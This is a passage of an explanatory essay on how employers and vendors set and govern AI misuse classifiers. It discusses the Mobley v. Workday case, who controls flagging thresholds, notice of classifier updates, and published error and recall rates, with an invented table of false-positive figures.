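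In the United States, the main test is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and the case was still in progress in early 2026.

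The agency argument would be stronger if the software suspends an employee's account automatically, or if managers discipline nearly everyone it flags, because the employer has then arguably delegated part of its disciplinary role. The argument is weaker if the employer chose the threshold and a reviewer reads each prompt carefully, because the software is then closer to an ordinary tool. Microsoft's triage agent is in between, since it picks out alerts that look urgent but leaves the verdict to a person.

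Even if Mobley won completely, the ruling would help only some wrongly flagged people, because the case concerns discrimination. The trainer would need evidence that the classifier flagged, say, older staff or speakers of a particular dialect more often for equally harmless prompts. Vendors have published very little about such differences, so she might have to sue to find out whether that evidence exists.

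### How much the vendor should decide

Customers have good reason to want control of the threshold because they know their own work and confidentiality duties. A single threshold set by the vendor would be wrong for many of them, as Anthropic's broad biology safeguards were for biologists.

But misuse also harms people outside the customer's organisation. In the earlier calculation, an organisation that ignored most of this harm set its cut-off about a hundred times too high. Someone who receives a real threat had no say in that decision, and a minimum level of detection set by the vendor might be her only protection. The vendor also wants to protect its reputation and sell its product, so it isn't neutral either. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that Anthropic's safeguards define acceptable risk for research and security teams worldwide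 "without any real public governance structure".

To inspect customers' settings for abuse, such as a threshold lowered to find union organisers, Microsoft would have to read the policy's keywords and the names of the people it covers. It would also need to know about the dispute in the claims office and judge whether the leak was real. More strangers would then know which employees were under suspicion, and a company that had kept its prompts from the vendor would have to disclose something almost as sensitive.

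A vendor can prevent some abuse by changing its product, without inspecting anybody. In late 2020 Microsoft launched Productivity Score, which let managers see how much named employees used email, chat and other tools. After privacy researchers and campaigners objected, Microsoft announced on 1 December that it would remove the names and report on the organisation as a whole. The change stopped employers from using the product to rank staff, whatever their motives.

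Misuse flags can't stay anonymous in the same way, because somebody has to speak to the person who wrote a credible threat. But a vendor could add milder limits, such as requiring two people to unlock names. It could also stop customers from setting a special threshold for a very small group unless they open a formal investigation with an end date. Determined employers could still get around these limits with other software, and Microsoft itself went on selling tools that score individuals. The limits would mainly stop casual snooping, which is probably more common than a planned campaign against a union.

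### Changes a vendor could make

The easiest improvement would be for the software to require a reason before an administrator can save a new threshold. A company can already make this a rule, but busy people forget rules. Some administrators would just type "noise", and dishonest ones would give a false reason. Still, if the administrator who exempted the sales team had written "too many false positives", an auditor could compare that claim with the two flags that had already reached compliance. The reason could stay in the customer's log, so the vendor would learn nothing about the staff.

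Notice of classifier updates would also be fairly easy for the vendor to give, but the wording of the requirement matters. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required it to notify customers if an update materially reduced the functionality of its services, and customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made a classifier block a fifth of all requests might have met that test, but one that made it miss twice as much misuse probably wouldn't have, because staff would have noticed only that the assistant refused less often.

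A better clause would cover any change that alters what a setting flags. Vendors can't always give advance notice, since they may have to fix a newly discovered jailbreak within hours, but they could still send the notice with the update and record the version number on each flag. For routine updates, they could keep the old version running for a month so customers could compare the two on their own prompts. That would cost the vendor more, but it would let an administrator adjust the threshold before the update affected anybody.

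Published error rates would help customers most, provided vendors gave them for each setting and for different kinds of text. In this invented example, 97% of a company's harmless prompts are ordinary correspondence and 3% are training scenarios:

| Severity setting | Correspondence wrongly flagged | Training scenarios wrongly flagged | Company's overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags low and above | 3% | 20% | 3.5% |
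| Flags medium and above | 0.4% | 6% | 0.57% |
| Flags high only | 0.05% | 1% | 0.08% |

The company can calculate the last column itself by weighting the two rates according to its mix of prompts. It would also learn that, at the medium setting, training scenarios cause about a third of its wrong flags, although they make up only 3% of its harmless prompts. It could then make a narrow exception for the training department without raising the threshold for everyone.

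Vendors would also have to publish recall, the share of actual misuse that each setting flags, or customers would choose the setting with the fewest wrong flags. Vendors may object that this tells attackers which settings are weak, but they could give the most sensitive figures to customers in confidence. A harder problem is that vendors could choose easy test prompts, so ideally an independent tester would run the same prompts through competing products.

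Minimum thresholds for severe harms are the most intrusive of these changes. Microsoft in effect already has one, because the loosest setting available to every customer still blocks content that the classifier rates as high severity. It could do the same for flags by not letting customers exempt any team from detection of, for example, plans for an attack. This would protect outsiders from some of the worst misuse, but it wouldn't have protected the elderly customers who received misleading letters from the sales team. A minimum broad enough to cover those letters would also flag much ordinary sales writing.

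Any minimum also produces wrong flags that the customer can't fix, as Bell's startup reported. A vendor that imposes a minimum should therefore let any customer challenge a wrong flag and get an answer within a fixed time. It should also decide exemptions based on what the customer does and how it supervises its staff. If a small charity for victims of violence has trained reviewers and a clear need to discuss threats, it has a better claim than a large company that merely has an account manager.
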